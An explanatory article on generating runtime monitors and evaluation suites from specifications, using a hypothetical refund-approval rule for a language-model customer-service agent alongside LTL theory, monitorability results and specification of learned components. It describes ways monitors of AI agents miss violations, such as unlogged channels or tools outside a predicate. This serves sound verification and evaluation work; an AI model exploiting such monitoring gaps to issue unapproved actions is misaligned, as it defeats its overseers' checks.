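# Automated generation of monitors and evaluation suites for learned AI systems

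## What is generated, and from what

Automated generation of monitors and evaluation suites is a branch of software engineering in which a program writes the checks on a system's behaviour from a specification, a statement of what the system must or must not do. A monitor is a program that reads the record of a run while the run is in progress and gives a verdict on whether it meets the specification. An evaluation suite is a collection of tests that engineers run on a system before release or between uses. Engineers have generated both for conventional software for decades. Many of the systems that now need checking contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as the image classifier in a car or the large language model (a program trained on text, which produces text in reply) behind a customer-service line.

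A generated check can run without errors and return thousands of verdicts, yet fail to test what the specification's writer meant. Whether a program can generate a check is therefore a separate question from whether that check tests the right thing.

### One rule and three products

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service agent, a language model with tools to look up orders, write to customers and issue refunds. The shop's rule is that the agent must not issue a refund until a supervisor has approved it.

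A program could make a monitor from this sentence. Each run of the agent leaves a trace, a recorded sequence of events: the customer complains, the agent looks up the order, the agent asks for approval, the supervisor approves, the agent calls the refund tool. The monitor has to store only which orders have an approval so far, and it reports a violation when the agent refunds an order without one. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart) distinguishes online monitoring, which checks the current run, from offline monitoring, which checks recorded runs. It also allows three verdicts. A refund with no earlier approval makes the verdict "false" whatever happens later, an approval that comes first makes it "true", and the verdict is "inconclusive" until one of these occurs.

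The program could also make an observer, a monitor that runs as a component in step with the system and raises a flag when it detects a violation. Rushby (2014), in *The Versatile Synchronous Observer*, recommends writing the observer in the same notation as the system model, because engineers then find it no stranger than adding a runtime check to a program. A model checker, which searches the states a system model can reach, can also look for any path that raises the flag, and so find a violation that no customer has triggered yet.

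Neither device, though, creates situations on a live system that would test the agent. If every customer in the first month is patient and every supervisor responds promptly, the monitor has nothing to report, and the shop learns little about what its agent does under pressure. An evaluation harness applies that pressure through test scenarios, and also includes the code that runs them on the system and the checks that score the results. One scenario might have a simulated customer insist that a supervisor already agreed on the telephone; another might deliver an approval for a different order.

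*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, includes a worked refund example built this way. The scoring checks the database for a resolved ticket and a processed refund, requires certain tool calls (verify identity, refund at most 100, send confirmation), and caps the conversation at ten turns. A language model, called a judge model in this role, also applies a written rubric with items such as whether the agent showed empathy. These checks would not catch a breach of the shop's rule, because supervisor approval is not among the required calls and the list does not specify whether their order matters.

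The word "harness" is used for both evaluation software and the software around an agent's model. De Macedo's *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) traces the term from horse tack to the test harness of ordinary software, then to the evaluation harness and finally the agent harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, distinguishes an evaluation harness, which wraps an agent to run it against tasks, from an agent harness, which wraps a model to make it act. "Scaffold" is a less confusing name for the layer around the model.

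A score depends on the scaffold as well as the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standardized scaffold and 55.4% in another. Similarly, in a test of the refund rule, a model that ignores the rule entirely would earn a perfect score if the scaffold refused every refund call until an approval was on file.

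### The oracle problem

An oracle is whatever decides whether an observed behaviour is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, dates the term to work by William Howden in 1978. By the time of the survey, researchers had been generating test inputs automatically for nearly four decades and had made many advances, but they had given much less attention to automating oracles, which remained a bottleneck.

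For the shop's agent, test inputs are easier to generate than oracles, which decide whether the agent behaved properly. A program can write a thousand conversations with difficult customers, and nearly all of them will be usable as inputs, but each one also needs a verdict on the agent's behavior. The oracle for the refund rule is simple because it only has to find two events in the trace and compare their positions. "Handle complaints fairly" has no such events to find, so the shop can ask a person, who is slow, or a judge model, which is itself a learned component and makes mistakes.

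Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a function from a sequence of stimuli and responses to true or false, which may be undefined on some sequences. They compare it with an imaginary oracle, the ground truth *G*, which always gives the right answer. An oracle *D* is sound if everything it accepts is right (*D(a)* implies *G(a)*) and complete if it accepts everything that is right (*G(a)* implies *D(a)*). For example, an unsound oracle can accept an unapproved refund. An incomplete one might reject a refund that a deputy supervisor approved, because the deputy's name is missing from a list. If the shop's rule permits deputies to approve refunds, that rejection is a false alarm, meaning a verdict of violation on behaviour that the specification permits.

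Faithfulness is the degree to which generated checks reject everything the specification forbids and accept everything it permits. Measuring only one of these gives very little information, because a monitor that always fires misses no violations and one that never fires raises no false alarms.

It is easy to mistake a faulty oracle for a faulty agent. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench. A researcher then found a grader that marked 96.12 wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991…, along with ambiguous tasks and tasks that could not be reproduced exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. Because the scaffold also changed, the 53-point gain cannot be attributed entirely to fixing the oracle.

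The same guide advises engineers to grade what an agent produced, not the path it took, because agents find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. That is sensible for most tasks but wrong for the refund rule, which requires approval before payment. At the end of a run, the database may hold both a paid refund and a signed approval even though the money went out an hour before the signature. Detecting this violation requires a record of the order of events.

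### From intent to verdict

Generation takes several steps, and part of the shop's intent can be lost at each one. Someone first puts the intent into words as a requirement. The requirement then takes a formal or operational form, which a program turns into an executable check. Running the check on a trace gives a verdict.

The shop presumably wants a responsible person to look at each case before any money leaves. The written sentence leaves open whether a goodwill voucher counts as a refund, whether a supervisor can approve twenty orders at once, and whether an approval expires. Anthropic observes that two engineers can read the same specification and form different ideas of how the system should treat edge cases. It proposes that a good task is one where two experts in the field, working independently, should reach the same pass or fail verdict.

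The formal specification comes next. It is written in a language with exact semantics, so that a program can decide whether a recorded run satisfies it. The specification is built from predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about one event or state, such as "this event is a refund" or "this event is a supervisor's approval". The language combines them with operators such as "not before". *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) requires each irreversible action on an object to have a prior approval for that same object. Omitting the words "for that same object" is a small change, but it would let a single approval permit every later refund.

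Sometimes the formal language cannot express the requirement. In *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems*, Schwenger (2020) wants a monitor to check that an aircraft's barometer delivers between 9 and 11 readings per second. His specification language, RTLola, guarantees that a monitor never needs more than a fixed amount of memory, but this requires the monitor to count only at set moments, once a second. If seven of one second's ten readings arrive in its second half, and seven of the next second's ten arrive in its first half, then fourteen readings arrive within a single second, but the monitor counts ten both times and reports no violation. The missed violation results from a limitation that RTLola's designers accepted in return for the memory guarantee, not from a mistake in translating the requirement.

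An operational form replaces the formula with something a harness can use directly, such as a scenario script or instructions for a judge model. It is quicker to write, but it keeps the vagueness of the original sentence.

Automation has the most to offer in turning a formal specification into an executable check, where a compiler can often build the whole monitor. The guarantees at this step cover only compliance with the specification, which may itself be wrong. For example, *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves that if a trace complied with the specification before a tool call, and the paper's system allows the call, the longer trace also complies.

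*interwhen* (2026) starts further back, from the written policy of a simulated retailer. A language model turns the policy into verifiers and a map of when each should run. One verifier, for example, checks that credit for a cancelled order goes only to the original payment source. The model also writes a specification of each rule and a machine-checkable proof that the verifier agrees with it. A person still has to confirm that the specification matches the policy text and that the rules do not conflict. This is much less work than writing the verifiers, and it includes checking the step from policy to specification, where meaning is easiest to lose.

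The last link depends on the trace. If supervisors approve refunds by telephone and nobody logs the calls, even a perfect monitor will raise false alarms about those refunds. If the agent can also move money with a "store credit" tool that the refund predicate does not cover, the monitor will miss those transfers. The central finding of *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* is that the value of such monitoring depends as much on what the trace contains as on how expressive the formal language is.

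Schwenger suggests that developers mark the moments in old logs when they expect an alarm, then run the specification over those logs and compare the results. Mismatches come mostly from errors in the specification or from people understanding the property differently.

### Two origins

The practice of runtime verification is older than its name, which comes from a 2001 workshop. Researchers in France working on Lustre, a programming language for control systems that react continually to their surroundings, were already writing safety properties as small companion programs. *Synchronous Observers and the Verification of Reactive Systems* (Halbwachs, Lagnier and Raymond, 1994), presented in June 1993, established these programs in the literature.

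Automated test generation developed separately from runtime verification, and the two fields have complementary gaps. Bauer and colleagues note that testers usually write an oracle directly rather than derive it from a high-level specification, while runtime verification derives the monitor but does not try to supply inputs that exercise the system.

*Validation of Synchronous Reactive Systems*, by Halbwachs and Raymond, uses observers both to generate test inputs and to check the system's behavior. In its example, every "danger" signal must lead to an "alarm" before the next "deadline". One observer checks this property, and a second describes the environment, in which a deadline never comes sooner than two cycles after a danger. A test tool named Lurette generates random inputs that satisfy the second observer and uses the first as the oracle. It picks each input only after the system has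 responded to the previous one, because a control system changes the environment it reacts to. A simulated customer must likewise choose each reply based on the agent's last response. Halbwachs and Raymond also point out that observers are executable, so an author can run one to check whether it expresses the intended property.

Rushby shows why an author would want to specify which generated tests are acceptable. In his example, a tool generated tests for a car's automatic gearbox in which the current gear could jump from 2 to 4 to 1. Adding an observer that accepted only changes of one gear at a time removed the jumps, but then the gear stayed constant for long stretches. Adding a condition that the gear must change at every step produced a single test of 51 steps that met all the coverage goals. Nobody had thought to write down either condition until the output looked wrong. Each was easy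 to add, because a program that recognizes a good test is usually much simpler than one that produces it.

### Systems whose code does not state their purpose

An ordinary refund program contains a line of code that refuses payment when approval is missing, and a reviewer can check that line against the rule. A language model's code performs general arithmetic on very large tables of numbers, and it can stay the same whether the model has learned to handle refunds or write poems. Training sets the numbers, and nobody can look up the refund rule among them. The shop may have put the rule in the model's instructions, but that makes compliance likely, not certain. The learned component therefore has no specification of its own that a generator could compile.

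An engineer can still monitor a system from outside. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls static verification of a whole system (proof from its code, without running it) impractical at present for pipelines that contain a language model, and presents runtime verification as a complement to such proof. Monitoring suits these systems because, as Bauer and colleagues note, it needs only observed runs and no model of what produced them. However, its verdicts cover only those runs. Language models also vary from run to run on identical input, so a single pass is weak evidence of reliability. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials will pass three in a row only about 42% of the time.

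The check may contain a learned component too. If the supervisor approves by typing "yeah, go ahead" into a chat, a model has to determine whether those words make the approval predicate true. *SoK* describes a tool, TemporalGuard, that turns conversation messages into predicates this way before applying a temporal rule. The rule is exact, but its verdicts can be no more accurate than the predicates it receives.

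### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can prove which specifications permit a monitor at all, and that a construction gives the right verdict on every trace. These proofs start from the formula, so they don't show whether the formula matches what anyone intended. Researchers test that with controlled translation tests, in which they give a program sentences whose correct formal versions they already know and count the matches. The resulting error rate applies only to sentences clear enough to have one agreed answer, and the shop's rule, with its vouchers and batch approvals, might not be one of them.

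Case studies of autonomous machines show that engineers can get a monitor running on particular hardware with particular sensors. They are poor evidence of how often this works, since one team typically picks the machine, the requirement and the faults.

Replaying recorded agent runs takes little compute and exposes false alarms on ordinary behaviour. But a recording doesn't show how the agent would have responded to a monitor's intervention. If a monitor had blocked a refund at step five, for example, the agent would have done something else at step six, which the log doesn't include.

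Validation studies of generated evaluations compare the scores with human judgement or with faults that researchers planted. These comparisons can show whether a score tracks the behaviour it is meant to measure, at least for the behaviours and faults included in the study. In audits of generated benchmarks, experts read each test and count the broken ones. Because they review only the tests that exist, they find bad questions far more readily than they notice missing ones.

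Reports from practice are the only source on whether people keep using generated checks after the first month and what the upkeep costs. These reports are selective and often come from people who sell the tool. Live deployment doesn't solve the oracle problem either, since Anthropic lists the lack of ground truth for grading as a weakness of production monitoring.

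## What theory says about turning a specification into a monitor

If a formal specification mentions only events that a monitor can reliably observe, a program can usually generate the monitor with no further human help. Computer scientists have proved this for several formal languages. The shop's refund rule, in its simplest form, is an easy case. They have also shown that some requirements need very large monitors, that others need memory for data such as order numbers, and that no monitor can ever give a verdict on some common ones, such as a rule that the agent must eventually answer every complaint.

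### Linear temporal logic on an unfinished run

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, is a formal language for statements about the order of events. Its formulas combine predicates such as "refund" using "not" (¬), "or" and two temporal operators. X p ("next") holds if p holds at the next step. p U q ("until") holds if q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that one. F p ("eventually") is short for "true U p", and G p ("always") is short for ¬F¬p. Each formula describes a single run, so LTL cannot express a requirement that compares runs, such as equal treatment of two customers.

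An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite trace, but a monitor only ever observes the beginning of one. Bauer and colleagues therefore define the verdict on a finite trace as true if every infinite continuation satisfies the formula, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise.

Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, interpret "inconclusive" as the absence of a truth value, not as a third one. This matters for generating monitors because, as their example shows, no rule can compute the verdict on a formula from the verdicts on its parts. Before any event arrives, "eventually a, or eventually not a" is already true, because every run must contain one or the other, yet each half alone is inconclusive. "Eventually b, or eventually not c" also has two inconclusive halves, but the whole is inconclusive too. The sets of traces that settle each part do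 combine correctly, which Amjad and colleagues prove and check in Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs.

### From formula to state machine

The construction by Bauer and colleagues uses Büchi automata. A Büchi automaton is a finite graph of states that reads an infinite trace. It accepts the trace if some path it can take on that trace visits an accepting state infinitely often.

1. It translates the formula into a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it, and translates the formula's negation into a second one.
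2. For each state of both automata, it checks whether any infinite trace starting there leads to acceptance. This is the emptiness check, and it takes time proportional to the size of the automaton.
3. It turns both into ordinary automata on finite traces, whose accepting states are the ones that passed the check. The first now accepts a finite trace if some continuation satisfies the formula, and the second accepts if some continuation violates it.
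4. It determinises both, so that each is in exactly one state after any trace. A state of the new automaton stands for the set of states that the old one could have reached.
5. It runs the two side by side as a single machine, the product. If the first automaton rejects the trace so far, the verdict is false. If the second rejects it, the verdict is true. If both accept, the verdict is inconclusive.
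6. It minimises the product by merging states that behave alike.

Bauer and colleagues prove that the machine gives the correct three-valued verdict on every finite trace. It reports a violation at the first event that makes one unavoidable, and no smaller deterministic machine gives the same verdicts.

But the machine can be enormous. For a formula of length *n*, the first step can produce a number of states exponential in *n*, and determinisation can add a second exponential, giving up to 2^(2^O(*n*)) states. Ignoring the constants, a formula of length 5 could need 2^32 states, or about four billion. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi have proved that some formulas need a deterministic monitor of doubly exponential size, so no algorithm can always avoid this growth.

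Formulas that engineers write seldom come near this bound. Bauer and colleagues generated monitors for 97 formulas from a collection that Matthew Dwyer and colleagues had based on a survey of real specifications. Mascle, Neider and colleagues (2018), in *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, repeated the experiment and report that none of these monitors had more than six states. Each state in a minimal machine represents all the histories that leave the same futures open, and checking a typical requirement, such as one event coming before another, involves distinguishing only a few kinds of history. Bauer and colleagues caution that the small sizes are due to the formulas in the collection, not their method. For harder formulas, a monitor can determinise as it runs by storing the set of states it could currently be in. This avoids the second exponential but requires more computation at each event.

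Formulas about the past allow a different design. *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (2026) describes monitors that are networks, with one node for each part of the formula. Each node stores a state and updates it at every step. An example formula with three basic predicates needs only seven nodes, although a node with a time limit must store a set of time intervals that can grow and shrink.

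A proof about a construction does not cover the software that implements it. When Mascle and colleagues compared their program with the one by Bauer and colleagues, the programs produced different monitors for one formula, one with a single state and the other with eight. The smallest monitor for a formula is unique, so either one of the programs or the script that converted the formula between them had a mistake. Mascle and colleagues left that formula out of their results.

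### The refund rule as a three-state machine

In LTL the refund rule becomes ¬refund U approval, meaning no refund until there is an approval. Bauer and colleagues work through a formula of the same shape, under which a program must not start a thread until it has finished initialising. Applied to refunds, the construction gives this machine:

| State | Verdict | After an approval | After a refund | After any other event |
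|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | inconclusive | Approved | Breached | Waiting |
| Approved | true | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Breached | false | Breached | Breached | Breached |

Suppose the trace is complaint, order lookup, approval, refund. The first two events leave the machine in "Waiting", since the run could still satisfy or violate the formula. After the approval, no continuation can violate the formula, so the automaton for the negation rejects and the verdict becomes true.

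The monitor is only as precise as the steps in its trace. If the log groups all events from the same second into one step, a refund and an approval in that second satisfy the formula, whichever came first.

The formula is also slightly stricter than the shop's rule. LTL's "until" requires the approval to arrive eventually, so a run in which nobody ever approves or pays a refund violates the formula, even though the shop's rule allows it. The rule needs "weak until", written W, where p W q also holds if p holds forever. Both formulas produce the same three-state machine, because they disagree only about infinite runs that contain neither event, and no finite trace can show that a run is one of those. Testing the monitor would therefore never reveal the mistake, but giving the same formula to a model checker would, because a model checker considers infinite runs.

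### Each refund needs its own approval

After the first approval, the machine stays in "Approved", so the agent can refund every order without triggering an alarm. But the shop wants each refund to have its own approval.

LTL can partly express this rule by requiring a new approval before each refund. The machine for that formula records only whether an unused approval exists. If a supervisor approves order 17 and the agent refunds order 18, the machine misses the violation. If a supervisor approves both orders and the agent then refunds both, the machine raises a false alarm at the second refund because it did not record that there were two approvals. Writing a separate predicate for each order would fix both errors, but only if the shop knew all its order numbers in advance. New orders arrive every day, and a machine with a fixed number of states cannot track an unlimited number of them.

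First-order temporal logic solves this by adding variables and the quantifiers "for every" and "there exists". The rule becomes "for every order *x*, whenever the agent refunds *x*, a supervisor has approved *x* since the last refund of *x*". In symbols, this is ∀x. G(refund(x) → Y(¬refund(x) S approval(x))), where Y means "at the previous step" and S means "since", the past-time counterpart of "until".

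A monitor for this formula can keep a table of order numbers. An approval adds a number, a refund removes it, and a refund for an order missing from the table is a violation. On the trace "approve 17, approve 18, refund 17, refund 18, refund 17", the monitor reports a violation at the last event. The table grows with the number of unused approvals, so the monitor no longer runs in fixed memory. The formula also treats two approvals of the same order as one, so a shop that pays some refunds in instalments would have to number its approvals as well as its orders.

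MonPoly, a tool by David Basin and colleagues, monitors specifications of this kind. Its language is metric first-order temporal logic, which has quantifiers and allows time limits on temporal operators such as "since". The language limits negation, so *A Scalable Querying Scheme for Memory-efficient Runtime Models with History* (2020) could use MonPoly for only one of the two properties in its comparison. Such limits exist because a table can hold the finite list of orders with an approval but not the infinite list of order numbers without one. DejaVu, a tool by Klaus Havelund, Doron Peled and Dogan Ulus, stores sets of values as binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs that can represent a set's complement as easily as the set itself.

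*Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) uses a "freeze quantifier", which stores a value from the current event and compares it with values elsewhere in the trace. It is weaker than full quantification ("for every"), but it seems to be enough for many applications, because a given data value often appears only once in an event. The refund rule is an example, since each refund event carries one order number.

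### A requirement that can never receive a verdict

Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace good if every continuation satisfies the formula, bad if none does, and ugly if no further events can make it good or bad. A formula is monitorable if it has no ugly traces, meaning that every finite trace can be extended to a good or bad one. All safety and co-safety properties are monitorable. Finitely many events are enough to reveal any violation of a safety property, such as "the agent never reveals a card number", or any satisfaction of a co-safety property, such as "the agent eventually greets the customer".

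The rule "every complaint is eventually answered", or G(complaint → F answer), belongs to neither class, and no monitor can ever decide it. After any finite trace, the agent could answer everything outstanding and no customer ever complain again. That would satisfy the rule, so the verdict cannot be false. It is also possible that one more customer complains and the agent never answers anyone again, which would violate the rule, so the verdict cannot be true either. The verdict therefore stays inconclusive forever. Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, give the same argument for requests and grants.

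Such rules are common. For 43 of the 97 formulas in the experiment by Bauer and colleagues (44 according to a later passage of their paper), the generated monitor had a single state with the verdict "inconclusive". These monitors are useless, even though the generator works correctly.

The proof applies only to runs that never end. If runs are finite and the monitor can see when one ends, then every property is monitorable, as Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) note in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*. A single customer conversation ends, so the shop could check at that point whether the agent had answered every complaint in it, but the service line as a whole keeps running. For such systems, some monitors give provisional verdicts, such as "currently violated", and withdraw them when the situation changes. A provisional verdict would let the shop see which complaints are open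 now, but it could not establish that the agent had broken the rule.

### How a generator can return a monitor for a different property

Spot's *Translating an LTL formula into a monitor*, a tutorial for a software library that converts LTL formulas into automata, gives an example of a monitor that checks less than its formula requires. The formula G(press → red U green) means that whenever somebody presses a button, the red light must stay on until the green light comes on, and green must eventually come on. Spot produces a two-state monitor that reports an error if both lights are off when somebody presses the button, or if red goes off before green comes on. But if red stays on forever and green never comes on, the monitor reports nothing, even though this violates the formula. The monitor actually checks G(press → red W green), with the weak "until".

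Spot translates the formula into a type of Büchi automaton, removes the parts that cannot lead to acceptance, strips the acceptance condition, determinises the result and minimises it. The weakening happens in the third step, because the acceptance condition was the only part of the automaton that required green to arrive at some point.

The tutorial explains this and gives a separate command that tests whether a formula is a safety property. An engineer who doesn't run that command still gets a working monitor, and the tutorial's printed automaton includes no warning.

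No monitor could detect more violations than Spot's does. Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022), in *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now*, prove that replacing a property with the smallest safety property that contains it preserves every "false" verdict and adds no new ones. But the engineer may wrongly believe the monitor is checking for the green light. For the complaint rule, the smallest such safety property permits every run, so the monitor never reports anything.

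Ciccone and colleagues propose monitors that detect when a verdict has become impossible and then stop. In one of their examples, a run satisfies the property if it starts with *a* and later contains *b*, or if it starts with *c* and then contains *d* infinitely often. A run that starts with *a* can still receive a verdict, so it is worth monitoring. If the run starts with *c*, no verdict is possible, so the monitor can shut down and report this. An engineer who sees the report at least learns that the requirement is going unchecked.

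### What the weaker verdicts of robust LTL mean

Mascle and colleagues instead give the monitor more kinds of verdict. Their robust LTL uses the same formulas as LTL but replaces true and false with four bits, which distinguish degrees of violation. For "always stable", the first bit records whether the system is stable at every step, the second whether it is stable at every step from some point on, the third whether it is stable infinitely often, and the fourth whether it is stable at least once. Each bit of the monitor's verdict can be 1, 0 or "?".

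In the paper's example, a drone should fly stably for its whole mission. Before take-off the verdict is ????. If the wind shakes the drone as it takes off, the verdict becomes 0???, because "always stable" is no longer possible. Once the drone steadies itself, the verdict becomes 0??1, which records that it has been stable at least once. An LTL monitor would have reported "false" at the first wobble and nothing new after that. However, the robust verdict stays at 0??1 if the drone starts shaking again and never recovers, so it misses this later failure.

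All 97 formulas are monitorable under the robust semantics, compared with 54 (56%) under ordinary LTL. For those 54, the robust monitors were on average about one and a half times as large as the LTL monitors. None of the 97 robust monitors had more than eight states, and 76 of them could give more distinct verdicts than their LTL counterparts.

The rise from 56% to 100% partly reflects a more lenient definition. A formula counts as monitorable in robust LTL if, after any finite trace, at least one of the four bits is already settled or could still be. For the complaint rule, the definitions imply that only the fourth bit can ever be settled. It becomes 1 as soon as the trace contains any event other than a complaint, such as an order lookup, because at that step there is no new complaint to answer. The first bit, which records whether the agent answers every complaint, stays at "?" forever,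 so the shop still can't find out whether the agent follows the rule, even though the rule now counts as monitorable.

### Grades of guarantee

Aceto and colleagues argue that we should ask what a monitor for a property can guarantee, because asking only whether the property is monitorable is too crude. They arrange these guarantees in a hierarchy, shown here from weakest to strongest with examples from the shop.

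| Guarantee | What the monitor can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Never gives a wrong verdict, but may never give one | Every complaint is eventually answered |
| Informative | Reaches a verdict on at least one run | An identity check comes before any refund, or the agent sends reports infinitely often |
| Persistently informative | Can still reach a verdict after any finite trace | The agent never reveals a card number and eventually closes the ticket |
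| Partially complete | Detects every violation, or every success | No refund comes before an approval |
| Complete | Detects every violation and every success | The first event is a greeting |

The last example assumes that runs are infinite. If a run can stop at any time, even before its first event, only trivial properties have a complete monitor.

The rule in the example about card numbers and tickets is monitorable in the sense used by Bauer and colleagues, because a leak of a card number is always possible and a monitor would report it. But the monitor will never report a ticket that stays open forever, which also violates the rule. Spot's tutorial counts only safety properties as monitorable, and Amara and colleagues require a monitor that catches every violation or every success, so both definitions exclude this rule. Anyone buying a monitoring tool would benefit from asking which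 definition its documentation uses.

### Deadlines

A deadline makes the complaint rule monitorable. If the agent must answer every complaint within 24 hours, a complaint still unanswered after 24 hours is a violation that no later event can undo. The monitor needs a clock, because a monitor that runs only when an event arrives might detect a missed deadline days late.

Bauer and colleagues had already extended their construction to a timed version of LTL. Amara and colleagues add a simple test for metric temporal logic, in which each "until" can have a time limit. The test involves writing the formula using only "not", "and" and "until", then counting the negations around every "until" that has no time limit. A monitor can detect every violation if all the counts are odd, and every success if all are even.

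Without a deadline, the complaint rule is ¬(true U (complaint ∧ ¬(true U answer))). The outer "until" is inside one negation and the inner one is inside two, so the formula fails both tests. If the inner "until" has a 24-hour limit, it no longer counts. Only the outer one then counts, and it is inside one negation, so the new rule passes the test for violations.

Amara and colleagues also provide compilers that turn formulas into monitors. They had to replace one compiler because the version of metric temporal logic in their earlier paper (2025) could not express the negation of an "until".

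The deadline does change the requirement, since an answer after 25 hours satisfies the old rule but breaks the new one, and someone at the shop has to choose the time limit. These results, like those of Aceto and colleagues, also assume a fixed, finite set of possible events, so they do not cover a rule that matches each answer to its own complaint by order number. MonPoly's language can express that rule because it supports both time limits and data.

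## Why learned components lack a specification to compile

A generator that builds monitors from temporal logic needs a formula, and the formula needs predicates that a program can evaluate on each event. "The agent issued a refund" is such a predicate, because the refund tool leaves a record. "The camera image shows a pedestrian" is not, because nobody knows how to write a program that decides it exactly. That is why engineers train a network to do it. The argument that learned components in general face this obstacle has three premises:

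1. To compile a monitor of whether a component does its task correctly, a generator needs a condition on observable events that separates correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour.
2. Engineers use learned components for tasks where nobody can state that condition.
3. Engineers do have labelled examples of the task, but these do not settle what the component should do with new inputs.

If all three hold, no generator can compile a monitor of task correctness for a learned component.

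The first premise only describes what a compiler needs. Two papers support the second. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) calls it "very hard, if not impossible" to formally specify a task that mimics human perception. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the impossibility of programming a function as one of two reasons for using machine learning in a safety-critical system. (The other is that a trained model can perform well on data it has not seen.) Honesty is no easier to define formally than what counts as a pedestrian. An answer can be false but honest, or true but misleading. Whether it is honest depends partly on what the model has learned about the question, and the trace does not record that.

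### When checking is easier than doing

The second premise may not hold for every useful learned component. Even if engineers could write an exact check of a component's answers, they might still need the component to produce those answers.

This is right for a yes-or-no classifier. A program that could decide whether the answer "pedestrian" is correct for any given image would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector. With a thousand possible labels, engineers could find the correct one by checking each in turn, which would take at most a thousand checks per image.

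But trying every answer stops working when there are too many. Seshia and colleagues point out that a network trained to sort a list has a complete traditional specification. The output must be in order and contain the same items as the input. A program can check this almost instantly for twenty different numbers, but those numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders, so trying each order until one passes is not a practical way to sort them. Ordinary programs already sort well, so school timetables are a more realistic example. It is easy to confirm that no teacher is in two rooms at once, but hard to find a timetable for which that is true. The refund rule is similar, because a few lines of code can compare approvals with refunds but cannot handle a conversation with a customer.

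A check can also use information that the component did not have. For example, one second after a car's vision component identifies an object, the car is closer to it, and a new image may show whether the component was right. That result comes too late to prevent an accident, but it can still go into a test report.

So the second premise has exceptions, mostly where the output is long or structured. It seems to hold for components that only sort inputs into a few human categories.

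### Specifying the system or its surroundings

Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the whole system when nobody can specify the component. Their example is automatic emergency braking, where a network detects obstacles and a controller applies the brakes. The requirement is G(vehicle moving → distance to obstacle > Δ), where Δ is the minimum safe distance. This formula doesn't mention pixels or define what an obstacle looks like. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) also argue for assuring the system instead of evaluating the model, in their case for newer systems built around language and vision models.

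The difficulty is measuring the distance. A simulator stores the position of every object, so an evaluation harness can apply the formula exactly. On the road, the distance may come from the same camera network that the monitor is supposed to check. If the network misses a pedestrian, the distance calculation also omits the pedestrian, and the monitor reports nothing. A separate radar would help. Without an independent sensor, the system-level formula is useful for generating tests but not very useful for generating monitors.

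A requirement on the whole system also doesn't automatically yield one for the component. Seshia and colleagues derived constraints on a network's inputs from the system requirement, but they describe these as a guide to where to search for failures, not as a specification of the network. Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath (2024) get closer in *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. They replace the network with a simplified probabilistic or worst-case model of its behaviour, and use a model checker to derive conditions on the network's outputs under which the system stays safe. They then run these conditions as monitors on the real outputs. This method does generate monitors for a learned component, but they check whether its outputs are compatible with safety, not whether they are true.

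Engineers can also specify the operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is meant to operate safely. Zheng and colleagues recommend a contract for each learned component that lists its assumptions, such as sensor quality and maximum delay, and the properties expected of its output. A program can check some assumptions directly, such as a speed limit or a camera's frame rate, but others, such as "no snow on the lane markings", need another classifier. Checking the assumptions shows whether the component is operating in the conditions it was built for, but not whether its output is correct, since a detector may be right in snow and wrong on a clear day. The conditions are also hardest to list where they matter most, because, as Bensalem and colleagues note, engineers turn to learned components when the environment is open and changing.

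### Relations between answers

Even if nobody can say which answer is correct, it may be clear how two answers should relate. Seshia and colleagues collect several requirements of this kind. Robustness means that a tiny change to an input should not change the answer. Semantic invariance means, for example, that a car is still a car after it moves to another part of the image. Monotonicity applies when inputs have a natural order. If applicant B is at least as creditworthy as applicant A in every respect, a lending network should treat B at least as well:

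∀x₁, x₂. x₁ ≤ x₂ → f(x₁) ≤ f(x₂)

Here f is the function that the network computes. Individual fairness requires similar outputs for similar people.

*Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) describes partial specifications as necessary conditions for correctness. These relations fit that description, but they are far from sufficient. For example, a detector that answers "no pedestrian" to every image is perfectly robust and invariant, and a lender that refuses everyone is monotone and treats similar people alike.

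*Deep Learning & Software Engineering* also notes that requiring robustness over all inputs makes no sense for a model that outputs categories. Many tiny changes can turn a picture of a pedestrian into a picture of an empty road. If no tiny change may alter the model's answer, both pictures must get the same answer. Engineers therefore require robustness only around particular inputs, which someone has to choose and label.

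Most of these relations are hyperproperties, which divide sets of traces into allowed and forbidden ones. An ordinary trace property, such as the refund rule, divides individual traces this way, so a monitor can judge each trace alone. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who earns 40,000 and accepts an otherwise identical one who earns 30,000. Together the two decisions violate monotonicity, but each is compatible with it, since the lender might refuse both applicants or accept both. A monitor that reads one application at a time therefore can't detect the violation.

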